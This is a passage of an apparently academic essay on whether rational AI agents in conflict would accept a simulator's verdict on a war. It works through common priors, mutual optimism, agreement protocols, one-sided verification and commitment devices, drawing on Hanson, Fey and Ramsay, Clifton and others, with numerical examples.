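In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) questions whether the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. Aumann had asserted in 1987 that anyone who takes a Bayesian view of the world must accept a standard notion of equilibrium, and his argument used a common prior. Gul considers two ways to read the model. On the first, the states and priors only record what each agent believes now, including its beliefs about the other's beliefs. The prior stage never happened, so it makes no sense to ask whether the agents agreed then.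 On the second, the agents did hold a prior before they knew anything, and Gul regards this reading as distinctly un-Bayesian.

The first reading suits people better than software, because nobody can identify a time when a general had beliefs but no experience. With software, a developer can sometimes tell when an agent received its initial settings, and could have chosen different ones. For such an agent, the prior stage happened at a particular time, and it makes sense to ask what caused those settings.

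Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, builds an argument on that question. He imagines each agent at an earlier point, when it does not yet know which priors it and the others will get. Its beliefs at that point are its pre-prior, which covers both the state of the world and the processes that hand out priors, such as genes or upbringing. Hanson then imposes a consistency condition called pre-rationality. If q_A is A's pre-prior, p_A and p_B are the priors that A and B actually received, and E is any event, then

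q_A(E | p_A, p_B) = p_A(E)

A's prior must be what A would get by starting from its pre-prior and then learning which priors everyone had received. This condition applies to each agent's beliefs separately, and Hanson doesn't assume that different agents have the same pre-prior.

Still, the equation is a demanding condition. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to decide whether an agent starts with a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 for some event in a future war. The toss has no bearing on the war, so an agent that knows about it must give the event the same probability whichever way the coin landed. By the equation, its prior must then be the same in both cases. The agent can't consistently hold 0.6 and admit that it would have held 0.4 if the coin had landed the other way.

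Hanson's example has two astronomers who have seen the same data and disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each has to believe that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only if a finite universe had really been more likely. Each must also believe that the other's prior does not depend on the truth in this way, except to the extent that it varies with their own. Ordinary genetic inheritance can't justify these beliefs, because it works the same way for both astronomers and doesn't depend on whether the universe is finite.

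So Hanson's result allows rational agents to have different priors, but only if they also disagree about where those priors came from. A could argue that its developer had tested its initial settings against hundreds of past conflicts. But A can show B the test results, and once B has seen that evidence, it no longer accounts for their disagreement. To defend the remaining difference, for which it has no evidence, A would need some reason to think that luck had favoured its priors over B's.

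This is a strong argument against an agent that insists on its prior after a verdict, but a weaker reason to expect that the agent will give way. The condition doesn't tell A which number to adopt instead of 0.6, and since pre-priors can differ, A and B might still disagree after correcting themselves. It also applies only to agents that reason about where their own beliefs came from, and developers might not build such agents.

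### Why both agents sign and one reneges

If priors can differ, the disagreement that makes a simulated settlement attractive also makes it unstable later. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning a fight at 0.6, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. With a prize worth 1, each side values fighting at 0.55. Together they would need at least 1.10 to settle, so no fixed split can satisfy both.

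The two agents can disagree too much to accept any fixed split and still sign a settlement decided by a simulator they both trust, meaning each expects its verdict to be right on average. A expects a verdict of about 0.6. B expects about 0.4, which would give B 0.6 of the prize. Each expects about 0.6 from the settlement and 0.55 from a fight, so both sign. They would also sign if they expected verdicts of 0.9 and 0.1, because each always expects to save its own cost of fighting.

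The trouble comes when the verdict arrives, since it can't match both expectations. Suppose each agent gives the verdict a weight w and its own earlier estimate the weight 1 − w. A's new estimate is 0.6(1 − w) + ws, and B's is 0.4(1 − w) + ws. With these estimates, the survival band becomes

0.6 − 0.05/(1 − w) ≤ s ≤ 0.4 + 0.05/(1 − w)

The last two columns of the table follow the agents after a verdict of 0.70, which is worse for B than B expected.

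| Weight on the verdict | Verdicts that survive | New estimates after a verdict of 0.70 (A, B) | Shares for A that both would then accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.60, 0.40 | none |
| one half | 0.5 only | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.60 only |
| three quarters | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.675, 0.625 | 0.625 to 0.675 |
| nine tenths | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.72 |

If each agent gives the verdict half the weight, already a large concession to a simulator it didn't build, the settlement holds only when the verdict is exactly even. Neither agent expected that verdict when it signed. A weight of three quarters is only just enough for the verdicts they did expect. The settlement is robust only when both agents defer almost completely to the simulator.

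A can foresee this problem before signing. Suppose both agents give the verdict half the weight, and it is 0.6, as A expects. B's estimate of A's chance then moves to 0.5, so fighting is worth 0.45 to B, more than its 0.40 share under the settlement. A should therefore expect B to renege if the verdict is the one A hopes for. A may still sign, because a broken settlement leaves it with the same fight it would have had without one. An agent's willingness to sign is therefore poor evidence that it will honour the result.

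A verdict may be useful even if one side rejects it, because it can bring the two estimates close enough for a settlement. The estimates started 0.20 apart, and no division was then better for both sides than a fight. If both give the verdict half weight, the gap shrinks to 0.10, which equals their combined costs of fighting. For example, after a verdict of 0.70 that B rejects, both would accept 0.60 for A. At half weight or more, there is always a division that both would accept rather than fight, whatever the verdict was. Whether they find it depends on how they bargain afterwards.

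Yildiz studies a closely related motive in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004). Two parties bargain over time, and each is too optimistic about its bargaining power, which Yildiz measures by the chance of making the next offer. Both wait because each thinks that events will soon prove it right and persuade the other to accept worse terms. Yildiz shows that sufficiently patient parties can wait a very long time. If neither side expects the other to learn, neither gains much by holding out, so optimism alone doesn't delay agreement for long.

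Using a simulator is like waiting for events to provide evidence, but faster. A and B each sign because they expect the verdict to persuade the other, and this expectation can undermine a peace that was available without the simulator. If the cost of fighting rises to 0.15 each, fighting is worth 0.45 to each agent, so both would prefer an even split to war. But each still expects about 0.6 from the simulator, and so has a reason to reject the even split. If both give the verdict half the weight, a verdict of 0.75 then fails because B accepts nothing above 0.70.

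### When more evidence fails to produce agreement

A and B could run the simulator a million more times and still not settle their dispute, because they disagree about how its results relate to the truth. Enough shared evidence will bring two agents' beliefs together if both know how the evidence depends on the truth and neither rules out anything the other considers possible.

Suppose A's real chance is either 0.7 or 0.3. A thinks 0.7 is three times as likely as 0.3, and B thinks the reverse, so their average estimates are 0.6 and 0.4 as before. Both think the simulator has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound simulator reports the real chance, and a faulty one is equally likely to report 0.7 or 0.3. The simulator reports 0.3.

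A thought a sound simulator had only a one-in-four chance of reporting 0.3 and a faulty one had an even chance, so it lowers its trust in the simulator from 1/2 to 1/3 and its estimate of its own chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5. B expected a sound simulator to report 0.3 three times in four, so it raises its trust to 0.6 and puts A's chance at 0.34. Fighting is worth 0.45 to A, much more than its share of 0.30, and no other division would satisfy both. Both have applied Bayes's rule correctly to the same report, and they now disagree about the simulator as well as the war.

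Repeated runs can't settle the dispute if the simulator has the same fault in every run. If it leaves out a weapon, for example, a million runs measure the simulator's odds precisely but don't measure how far they are from the real odds. "A is weak" and "the simulator understates A's strength" fit the output equally well, so each agent chooses between them by its prior. Repetition would help if a faulty simulator gave a fresh random answer each time, because a long series of identical answers would then suggest that the simulator was sound.

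Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), prove that agents who are unsure how signals relate to the truth can still disagree widely after seeing an unlimited number of the same signals. Whether a vanishingly small amount of doubt is enough to cause this depends on how likely the agents think large distortions in the signals are. If the probability they assign to a distortion falls very quickly with its size, as in a bell curve, they approach agreement as their doubt shrinks. If it falls slowly, so that large distortions stay fairly plausible, substantial disagreement can remain.

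Agents in this position need evidence about the simulator itself, which more of its output doesn't provide. They could run it on past wars whose results are known, or test the disputed weapon in the field. The field test is better if the objection concerns something new, because no past war will have included it.

### Choosing a prior for AI agents

Developers could try to prevent the disagreement before their agents meet. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers several developers who each release an agent to act for them. The usual solution concept for games with private information requires a common prior over what each player might know. Clifton sees no reason to expect separately built agents to have one unless their developers coordinate. This prior selection problem is easy to overlook because choosing one's beliefs seems odd,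 but many priors may be reasonable for an agent with limited computing power, whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network.

Clifton illustrates the danger with an example in which one agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target. The Target doesn't know whether the Threatener has committed itself to carrying out its threat. Suppose the Target loses 3 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It should then give in if it puts the probability of a commitment above 0.3. A Threatener that can commit will do so only if it expects the Target to give in. If it assumes that the Target starts from a probability of 0.4, it commits. But if the Target actually starts from 0.2, it refuses, and the Threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. A shared prior of either value would have prevented this, because at 0.4 the Target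 gives in and at 0.2 the Threatener doesn't commit.

Clifton points out that agents have a motive to misreport their probabilities if the reports are simply averaged. In the dispute over the prize, A's honest report of 0.6 and the other agent's 0.4 average to 0.5, but A can raise the average to 0.6 by reporting 0.8. Clifton prefers that the developers agree in advance on a formula that scores how well any probability fits the evidence both agents have seen. In high-stakes encounters, the agents then use whichever probability scores best.

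The developers then have to agree on the formula. In a research agenda, Clifton asks how players could agree on a prior, and on the model that turns strengths into chances of winning, without creating a regress of bargaining problems. For example, suppose A and B must decide how much the simulator should count drones, and one setting gives a verdict of 0.6 while the other gives 0.4. The choice between settings is worth a fifth of the prize, so they have as much reason to fight over it as over a fifth of the territory. They could use another procedure to choose the setting, but if they can foresee its result, they will dispute that procedure for the same reason.

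The agenda suggests that the parties might defer to a third party they both trust, which would estimate the quantities from public data, and asks what would make such a party trustworthy to both. It may work better for developers to agree on a scoring rule years before any particular dispute. They don't know then whether counting drones heavily will help or hurt them, so each has much less at stake in the choice. This works less well when one developer already knows it will specialise in drones. A shared prior may also not be enough, since Clifton notes that agents might not even model their interaction as the same game.

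### Agreement without a common prior

Two recent papers prove that agents can reach agreement without assuming a common prior at the start. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) lets the agents' priors differ but assumes that each agent knows which states the other can tell apart. Each message they exchange lets the receiver rule out some states. Eventually their information is fine enough that whatever they believe is consistent with some common prior. They construct that prior, adopt it, and continue with the kind of exchange Aaronson analysed.

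Fey and Ramsay's six states show what has to change for such a prior to exist. Neither A nor B can tell state 2 from state 6. If A thinks state 2 is more likely and B thinks state 6 is, their information can't explain the difference, so it must come from their priors. Once both can recognise state 6, they can no longer disagree in this way, and any remaining difference in their beliefs could have come from information alone.

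For two agents and one question, Nayebi's bound on the number of messages has a term proportional to the number of states, which Aaronson's lacks, plus a term of the order of 1/(ε²δ²). If the outcome of a war depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion states, so the first term is of the order of a billion messages. Nayebi shows that agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face a further exponential slowdown.

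A more basic difficulty is that a message can reveal only what its sender knows. Nayebi's proof relies on some message surprising one of two disagreeing agents and letting it rule out a possibility, but this need not happen when their priors differ. If neither agent can tell state 2 from state 6, no message between them will distinguish those states. If A and B have pooled all their evidence and still hold 0.6 and 0.4, they can predict each other's announcements perfectly and learn nothing from them. The procedure can resolve disputes in which one of the agents holds the missing information, but resolving a dispute that comes purely from different priors requires outside evidence.

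*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prior with a track record. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model take turns announcing predictions about a patient until their predictions are close enough. Both then receive the outcome and move on to the next patient. Each must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. In all the cases where the doctor had just said 0.4 and the model replied 0.6, the event must have occurred 60 percent of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and at every stage of the conversation, with the roles reversed when the doctor replies.

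This condition makes it hard for the two parties to keep disagreeing. Suppose that in exactly 100 cases the model opened with 0.6, the doctor answered 0.4, and the model repeated 0.6. The doctor is calibrated only if the event occurred in 40 of those cases, and the model only if it occurred in 60, so they can't both be calibrated. Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties are calibrated over a long enough series, they come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound without assuming a common prior, and the final predictions are more accurate than those either party began with. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into a calibrated partner.

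However, the guarantee covers most cases in a long series, and a war over a valuable prize may happen only once. If δ is 0.1, the parties may fail to agree in a tenth of cases, and the biggest conflict could be one of them. Collina and colleagues also prove a version for a single case, but it requires two Bayesians who share a correct prior over the situations they might face, and A and B don't share one.

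Calibration also needs outcomes. The doctor's and the model's judgments can be checked against what happened to every patient, but a conflict that A and B settle has no outcome to check. The agents could still build a record from conflicts too small to be worth avoiding, such as skirmishes, exercises or limited cyberattacks, by predicting each result, fighting, and comparing. After several hundred of these, an agent whose objections had usually been wrong would have good reason to doubt its next one. But A can reply that drones matter more in a large war than in a skirmish, which a record of skirmishes can't test.

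## The case that the predicted loser will reject even if both are rational

Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem protects a verdict only where either side can insist on it, but an agent with its own forces can break a settlement by attacking without anyone's consent. The agent that a verdict favours has little reason to dispute it, so it seems natural to expect the predicted loser to be the one that rejects it.

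Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”*, show how much the 2007 theorem depends on the power to insist. Without that power, and with the terms fixed, war occurs in every state of the world in which one side would rather fight than accept the terms.

### One optimistic agent is enough

Fey and Ramsay themselves drop this power in their 2011 paper. The two sides still have a common prior and private information, and the settlement is still fixed, but either side can now start a war alone. As before, a side is optimistic if it prefers war to the settlement given its own information. In a simulated settlement, the optimistic side is an agent that would reject the verdict.

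The theorem concerns pure-strategy equilibria, in which each side follows a definite plan and neither could gain by changing its own plan alone. War has a positive probability in every such equilibrium if and only if one side is optimistic in at least one possible state.

To prove this, suppose that A is optimistic in some state and that there is an equilibrium without war. In that state, A receives its share of the settlement but expects more from attacking. It would therefore gain by changing its plan, so this is not an equilibrium. Now suppose that neither side is optimistic in any state and that both plan always to accept. An attacker would give up the settlement for a war it values no more highly, so neither side gains by changing its plan, and a peaceful equilibrium exists.

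The theorem only requires A to be optimistic in some state that could have occurred. If one result in a hundred from A's field trials would make it fight, then before the trials are run there is some risk that war will follow, even if A turns out to be content. The theorem doesn't give the size of this risk, which could be one in a million. It also treats the two sides alike, so it doesn't support the claim that the predicted loser is the one who will reject.

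Fey and Ramsay also prove that mutual optimism is never necessary for war in these games. If war sometimes happens when both sides are optimistic, it must also happen in some state where at least one side isn't. They compare this to an office that two students share. The light may often be on when both are in, but either could have switched it on alone.

### What a rival's acceptance reveals

Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, call the estimates behind the definition of optimism naive because they ignore what a side could infer from its rival's choice. If the rival attacks, there will be a war whatever I do. My choice matters only if the rival accepts the settlement, so I should decide as if I knew that it had accepted. A rival that accepts is probably weaker than average, which makes fighting look better.

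Fey and Ramsay compare this inference to the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field, each with its own estimate of how much oil the field holds. The highest bidder tends to be the company that overestimated most, so a sensible bidder estimates the field's value assuming everyone else bid less. In the dice game, where a contest needs both players' consent, this reasoning makes players more cautious, because an opponent who agrees to play probably has a high number. When either side can attack alone, the same reasoning can make them bolder.

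Their first example shows it working in both directions. Two countries would split a prize evenly if neither attacked, and each is equally likely to be any of three types. One type can attack with a new weapon such as poison gas, another can only defend against it, and the third can do neither. Each country knows its own type but not its rival's. The table gives a country's chance of winning.

| The country can | Rival can attack | Rival can only defend | Rival can do neither | Average |
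|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| only defend | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| do neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

Suppose war reduces each country's payoff by 0.05. Countries of the first two types are optimistic because they value war at about 0.52 on average, slightly more than their half of the prize. But in the only equilibrium, only the countries that can attack with the weapon do so. If such a country assumes that its rival will accept, the rival must be one of the two types that cannot attack with it. The country's chance of winning is then 0.6, and war is worth 0.55. Under the same assumption, a country that can only defend has a 0.5 chance of winning, so war is worth 0.45. It was optimistic because of the rivals it would beat most easily, but those rivals will attack anyway.

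If two purely defensive countries meet, both are optimistic but they don't go to war. If a country with the weapon meets one with neither ability, they go to war although only one is optimistic. Five of the nine pairings end in war.

Giving one side more information can make this worse. Suppose two purely defensive countries meet, and one learns its rival's type. The informed country knows the odds are even and has no wish to fight. But a fully informed country would not attack a defensive rival whatever its own type was, because its chance of winning would be 0.3 or 0.5, so the rival learns nothing from its restraint. The rival goes back to its average chance of 0.57 and attacks.

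In Fey and Ramsay's second example, war can happen even though no type is optimistic. Two of the three equally likely types are sound, and the third is vulnerable. A sound country beats a vulnerable one with probability 0.65, and all other contests are even. Averaged over possible rivals, a sound country wins 55% of the time and a vulnerable one 40%. If war costs each country 0.10, neither type expects fighting to be worth more than half of the prize.

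In one equilibrium, everyone accepts the settlement. But suppose each country expects any sound rival to attack. Then its own choice matters only against a vulnerable rival, and war against a vulnerable rival is worth 0.55 to a sound country. So every sound country attacks, as expected, and war breaks out in eight pairings out of nine. Which equilibrium comes about depends on what the countries expect of each other. Two agents who would keep the peace in a world where agents usually honour verdicts could therefore fight in one where they don't, even with the same evidence and verdict.

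The inference from acceptance is weaker if agents have several reasons to accept. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, argues that a state may choose war because it has good information about its strength, or because it is resolved enough to fight even with poor odds. Its rival cannot tell which. Debs thinks that Russian officials in 1914 had little confidence in victory but preferred war anyway, so their mobilisation was poor evidence of Russian strength. Similarly, if B honours a verdict, it may be weaker than A thought, or it may want to avoid the losses from fighting.

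### Slantchev and Tarar's objection

Slantchev and Tarar argue that mutual optimism does cause war. They object that the 2007 rules let one side impose terms on the other, which prevents war even when neither side has private information. They conclude that the theorem cannot show whether optimism causes war.

They make a similar reply to the idea that countries with a hot line would always find a way to avoid war. If the satisfied side can answer every threat with another round of talks, it never has to concede anything, and the dissatisfied side is left with terms it considers worse than war. On this view, the danger that talks will end makes a country offer more.

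They add in their appendix that the 2007 theorem also requires terms that don't reward toughness. Suppose one side gains an extra 0.01 by standing firm if the other gives way, but loses 0.10 if the other turns out to prefer war. That side does better by standing firm as long as it thinks the chance of war is below about 9%. Letting the parties haggle a little over a verdict may therefore be more dangerous than allowing no haggling.

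Slantchev and Tarar also doubt the comparison between a war and a bet. A trader who has good news about an asset wants to hide it, so that others will still trade. A state that learns it is strong usually wants its rival to know, because the rival may then offer better terms. But a weak state also wants to look strong, for the same reason. When A announces that it is ready to fight, B therefore learns less than a trader would from a firm offer to bet. This is a good objection to applying the no-trade theorem to threats, but it is weaker against inferences from an actual attack.

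They also offer a positive argument, based on their model in which one state makes a single offer to an opponent of unknown strength. With the figures given earlier, they call the first state optimistic if it puts the chance of a strong opponent below two thirds, and the opponent optimistic if it is strong. War then occurs exactly when both are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay reply that this is true by definition. Two thirds is special only because the state makes the risky offer below it, so calling the state optimistic below that point guarantees the result. They also object that the opponent knows the real odds, and they don't see how it can be optimistic about odds it knows. Finally, they show that the match between optimism and war disappears if there is even a tiny chance that the state making the offer is slightly stronger or weaker than usual. Under a standard restriction on how the opponent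 interprets surprising offers, a weak opponent must then sometimes fight too.

In another of Fey and Ramsay's bargaining models, each country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and neither knows the other's strength. Suppose a strong country beats a weak one 80% of the time, countries of equal strength have even odds, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. On average, war is worth 0.60 to a strong country and 0.30 to a weak one. These values add to 0.90, so when a weak country makes an offer to a strong one, some divisions of a prize worth 1 are better for both than war. Fey and Ramsay prove that the strong country nevertheless rejects whatever the weak one offers. The weak country won't offer enough to satisfy a strong rival, because it hopes that its rival is weak.

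Much of this argument is about what counts as mutual optimism. But both pairs of authors agree that an agent can break a settlement on its own if it expects to do better by fighting, which is the point that matters most for a disputed verdict.

### Which agent rejects

To tell whether this agent will be the predicted loser, we need to know how often each agent's evidence would lead it to reject. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody knows how large the errors in a real simulation would be.

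Suppose A and B share a prior under which A's real chance of winning follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in about two thirds of such conflicts. The simulation's verdict is the real chance plus an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each agent then makes a private estimate of A's chance, perhaps from a field trial, with an independent error that has the same standard deviation. Fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 0.05, and the verdict is 0.30.

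The prior, the verdict and the private estimate are all equally reliable, so an agent should simply average them. If A's private estimate is x, it concludes that its chance is

(0.5 + 0.30 + x) / 3

If the settlement pays A the raw verdict of 0.30, A rejects when this average is above 0.35, which happens when x is above 0.25. Before any private evidence comes in, the best estimate of A's chance is 0.40, halfway between the prior and the verdict, so x is likely to be near 0.40. Its standard deviation is about 0.12, because A's real chance is still uncertain and the private estimate adds its own error. So x is above 0.25, and A rejects, about 89% of the time.

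B rejects only if it puts A's chance below 0.25, which would require its private estimate of that chance to be below −0.05. Since a real chance can't be negative, an estimate that low could only come from a large error, and it occurs in about one in 8,000 cases.

These figures seem to confirm that the predicted loser is the one to reject, but mainly because the simulation's report is too extreme, rather than because of A's private evidence. Of all the conflicts in which this simulation reports 0.30, A would win about 40%. Without any private evidence, both agents would therefore put A's chance at 0.40, fighting would be worth 0.35 to A, and A would reject every time. B would agree with A's reasoning. A simulation can be right on average for any given real chance and still be too extreme whenever it reports something unusual, because unusual reports are more likely to contain large errors.

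The remedy is to adjust the verdict towards the prior before dividing the prize. If the settlement gives A 0.40, A rejects only if x is above 0.55, and B rejects only if its own estimate of A's chance is below 0.25. Each happens about 11% of the time, so the predicted loser is no more likely to reject than the predicted winner.

The next table shows variations on the example. A verdict of 0.50 needs no correction, and the difference between the agents grows as the verdict moves away from 0.50. Halving the standard deviation of the simulation's error makes the difference much smaller, and higher costs of fighting make most agents more tolerant.

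| Case | A's share | A rejects | B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict 0.30, raw | 0.30 | 89% | 0.01% |
| Verdict 0.30, corrected | 0.40 | 11% | 11% |
| Verdict 0.45, raw | 0.45 | 27% | 3% |
| Verdict 0.45, corrected | 0.475 | 11% | 11% |
| Verdict 0.30, half the error, raw | 0.30 | 29% | almost never |
| Verdict 0.30, half the error, corrected | 0.34 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Verdict 0.30, double the costs, raw | 0.30 | 50% | almost never |
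| Verdict 0.30, double the costs, corrected | 0.40 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Even after correction, at least one agent rejects the verdict about 22% of the time in the basic example. Both reject it only 0.3% of the time, so in nearly every failure only one agent rejects it, as one would expect from Fey and Ramsay's work.

These percentages rest on naive estimates, which ignore what the other agent's acceptance would reveal. If both agents account for it, each rejects the corrected verdict about 12.6% of the time instead of 11%. Under the raw verdict, B's chance of rejecting rises proportionally more, from one in 8,000 to about one in 700, but remains very small. It rises because A accepts 0.30 only if its own evidence is poor, so B can infer from A's acceptance that A is weaker than it looked.

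In this example, the predicted loser is more ready to reject only because the settlement follows a verdict that both agents know is too extreme. Rational losers are therefore not always more ready to reject than winners. Developers could prevent this difference by agreeing on the correction before the simulation runs, or by building a simulator that already accounts for the prior.

### When the correction fails

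A verdict has to be corrected towards some prior, and agents with different priors may not agree on which one to use. Suppose the earlier pair, who began at 0.6 and 0.4, both give the verdict half the weight. After a verdict of 0.30, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.45, and B puts A's chance at 0.35. If the settlement uses B's prior for the correction, A receives 0.35. Fighting is worth 0.40 to A, so A rejects. If the settlement uses A's prior, A receives 0.45 and B receives 0.55. Fighting is worth 0.60 to B, so B, the predicted winner, rejects. A correction towards 0.5, halfway between the two priors, gives A 0.40 and B 0.60, which leaves both indifferent between settling and fighting.

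Different priors can therefore lead either agent to reject the settlement. The predicted loser is more likely to reject it if the rule favours the predicted winner's prior or if there is no correction.

Self-serving reading of the evidence has a similar effect. If A reads its private evidence as 0.10 more favourable than it is, its final estimate rises by a third of that, and its chance of rejecting the corrected verdict goes from 11% to about 34%. If B makes the same mistake in its own favour, B also rejects about 34% of the time. Equal bias in both agents therefore makes the settlement much more likely to fail, but it doesn't make the loser more likely to reject than the winner. For that, the bias would have to be stronger in the agent that had just received bad news.

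### Why a weaker side might hold out

Weaker states sometimes refuse the terms of much stronger ones. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, notes that Ukraine resisted Russia's 2022 invasion even though Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities by a widely used measure. Debs asks how both sides in such a war could rationally see a path to victory.

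In Debs's model, a strong country makes a harsh offer that only an opponent with weak forces and little resolve would accept. If the opponent refuses, they fight a battle. If the battle doesn't decide the war, the strong country makes another offer, which is more generous if its own resolve is low. The strong country hopes its opponent will collapse in the first battle, while the weak country hopes to survive it and find that its enemy has grown tired of fighting. Debs applies the model to the war between Japan and the United States from 1941 to 1945.

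This gives a predicted loser a reason to fight even if it never expects to win. Suppose a simulation fights every run to the finish, and A wins 30% of them. If B would often give up early and offer A better terms, fighting is worth more to A than 0.30 minus its costs. A then has a sound objection to the verdict, even if the simulation models the military balance accurately. A better simulation would include the bargaining that happens during a war, but that would require an estimate of B's resolve, which B has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

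Debs also discusses a more familiar argument by Todd Sechser, in which a weak state resists a strong one to gain a reputation for toughness, because it expects further demands if it gives in. Debs is not convinced that weakness leads to this kind of resistance. Sechser's model assumes that the weak side considers future disputes more likely than the strong side does, and Debs sees no clear reason why it should. In Debs's own model, a weak side that fears later demands mostly asks for better terms at the start.

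### When only the loser checks the model

A has an obvious motive to look for mistakes in a simulation it has just lost, while B may be happy to leave the model alone. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) study this kind of one-sided scrutiny in *Learning When to Fight*. In their model, one state makes a final offer to another that doesn't yet know its own strength. Before receiving the offer, the second state can spend resources to learn its strength in secret. Their examples include secret exercises, weapons tests and proxy wars. Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be.

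Learning is worth the effort only if it might change a decision. A state that expects an offer to be far better or far worse than war will make the same decision almost regardless of what it learns. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that learning is most valuable when the offer leaves the state exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. This is a problem for a proposer, because the smallest offer that an uninformed opponent will accept also gives that opponent the strongest reason to investigate.

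Their way of valuing information applies to a verdict. Suppose that after a report of 0.30, A's real chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60, that a thorough check would reveal it, and that fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 0.05. If A's share is corrected to 0.40, the midpoint of that range, A accepts without a check. If A does check, there is a 37.5% chance it finds that its chance is above 0.45, in which case it should fight. Its average gain in those cases is 0.075, so the check is worth about 0.028 to it. The check is worth the same to B, which might find that A's chance is below 0.35, so losing doesn't by itself give A a stronger motive to investigate a corrected verdict.

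The raw verdict instead gives A 0.30 and B 0.70, and checking is worth about 0.028 to A but only 0.003 to B. This is the situation in which the loser checks and the winner doesn't. But without a check A would reject a share of 0.30, and a check gives it a 37.5% chance of discovering that it should accept. Gibilisco and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where a state that learns it is weaker than it thought may accept a poor offer it would otherwise have refused.

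A may also be the only agent able to check, for example if the dispute is about its own drones. With the corrected share of 0.40, A then rejects 37.5% of the time. If B doesn't know about the check, it always accepts, so an observer of many such settlements would see only predicted losers reject. Each rejection would be correct, since A would have better odds than the settlement assumed.

However, if B knows that A has checked, the predicted winner may reject instead. B can infer from A's acceptance that A's real chance of winning is below 0.45. The average of the remaining possibilities is 0.325, so fighting is worth 0.625 to B, more than its share of 0.60. B, the stronger agent, attacks because A has accepted, making the same inference as in Fey and Ramsay's examples.

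Gibilisco and colleagues show that war is most likely when the receiver's cost of checking its chance of winning is moderate. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70, and each side's cost of fighting is again 0.05. By their formulas, if checking costs more than 0.05, the receiver never checks, the proposer offers 0.45, and there is peace. If checking costs less than 0.0125, the receiver always checks. The proposer then lowers its offer to 0.35, because a higher offer would give away more than it saved by avoiding wars, and war follows 75% of the time.

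Just above that cost, the receiver learns its strength only about 89% of the time, but the proposer still makes the low offer. When the receiver hasn't learned its strength, it always rejects that offer, so the risk of war rises to 78%. As the cost of learning rises further, the proposer makes the higher offer more often, and the risk falls towards 44%, then drops to zero at a cost of 0.05.

Secrecy causes much of the trouble in these examples, because one agent knows the real odds and the other has to guess. Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that a state might at least announce that it has investigated, while keeping the results secret. In the dispute over the corrected verdict, that would be the worst thing A could do, since B attacks when it knows that A has checked and accepted. A test that both agents watch is safer. If it shows that A's real chance is 0.50, the verdict fails, but both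 agents now prefer any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 to a fight.

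## The case that a commitment made beforehand settles the matter

In the examples so far, an agent saw the verdict and then decided whether to fight. On the fourth view, the agents give up that decision before the simulation runs. A can still believe that its real chance was 0.40 when the verdict gave it 0.30, but it can no longer act on that belief. The agents only have to agree that signing is better than not signing, as the pair with priors of 0.6 and 0.4 did. They can still disagree about the conflict, the simulator or each other's priors.

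To settle the matter, a commitment must be more than a promise. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes commitment mechanisms as ways for an agent to bind itself that others can see. Its example is from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. An AI agent might do something similar by handing its forces to a successor program whose instructions its rival can inspect.

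### The exchange on LessWrong

In June 2017, participants on the online forum LessWrong discussed whether highly rational AIs would ever go to war. One suggested that two AIs on the brink of war could agree on a procedure that predicts the outcome and commit in advance to accept the result. The procedure might be a simulated war, or a real one in 1% of the universe. To enforce such deals, the same participant proposed that the two AIs jointly build a successor at a site they both monitor and gradually move all their resources to it.

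Another participant, who had Fearon's paper in mind, doubted this would work. If agents know too little about each other to bargain, they may also know too little to commit to exchanging information and then bargaining. B may also want to keep a weapon secret for a real war, as Japan kept its plans secret in 1904, but a simulation that counts the weapon may reveal it. The first participant replied that A could commit to giving B a larger share if an inspection confirmed the weapon. But A would learn from the request for an inspection alone that there was something to look for.

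DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give a formal answer to this kind of objection in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In their example, a country has an army of unknown strength and a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to measure the army would also find the weak point. The country's rival would lose on average if it attacked one of the places at random, but would gain if it knew which one was weak. A strong country may therefore keep inspectors out, even though proof of its strength would get it better terms, and this can lead to war.

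DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side submit a device that decides both what to do and what to reveal, depending on the other side's device. The strong country can then open its bases only to a rival whose device commits it to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone. A rival with any other device learns nothing and faces a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any achievable outcome, including one that wastes nothing, can be an equilibrium if it gives each agent at least as much as it could get while being punished.

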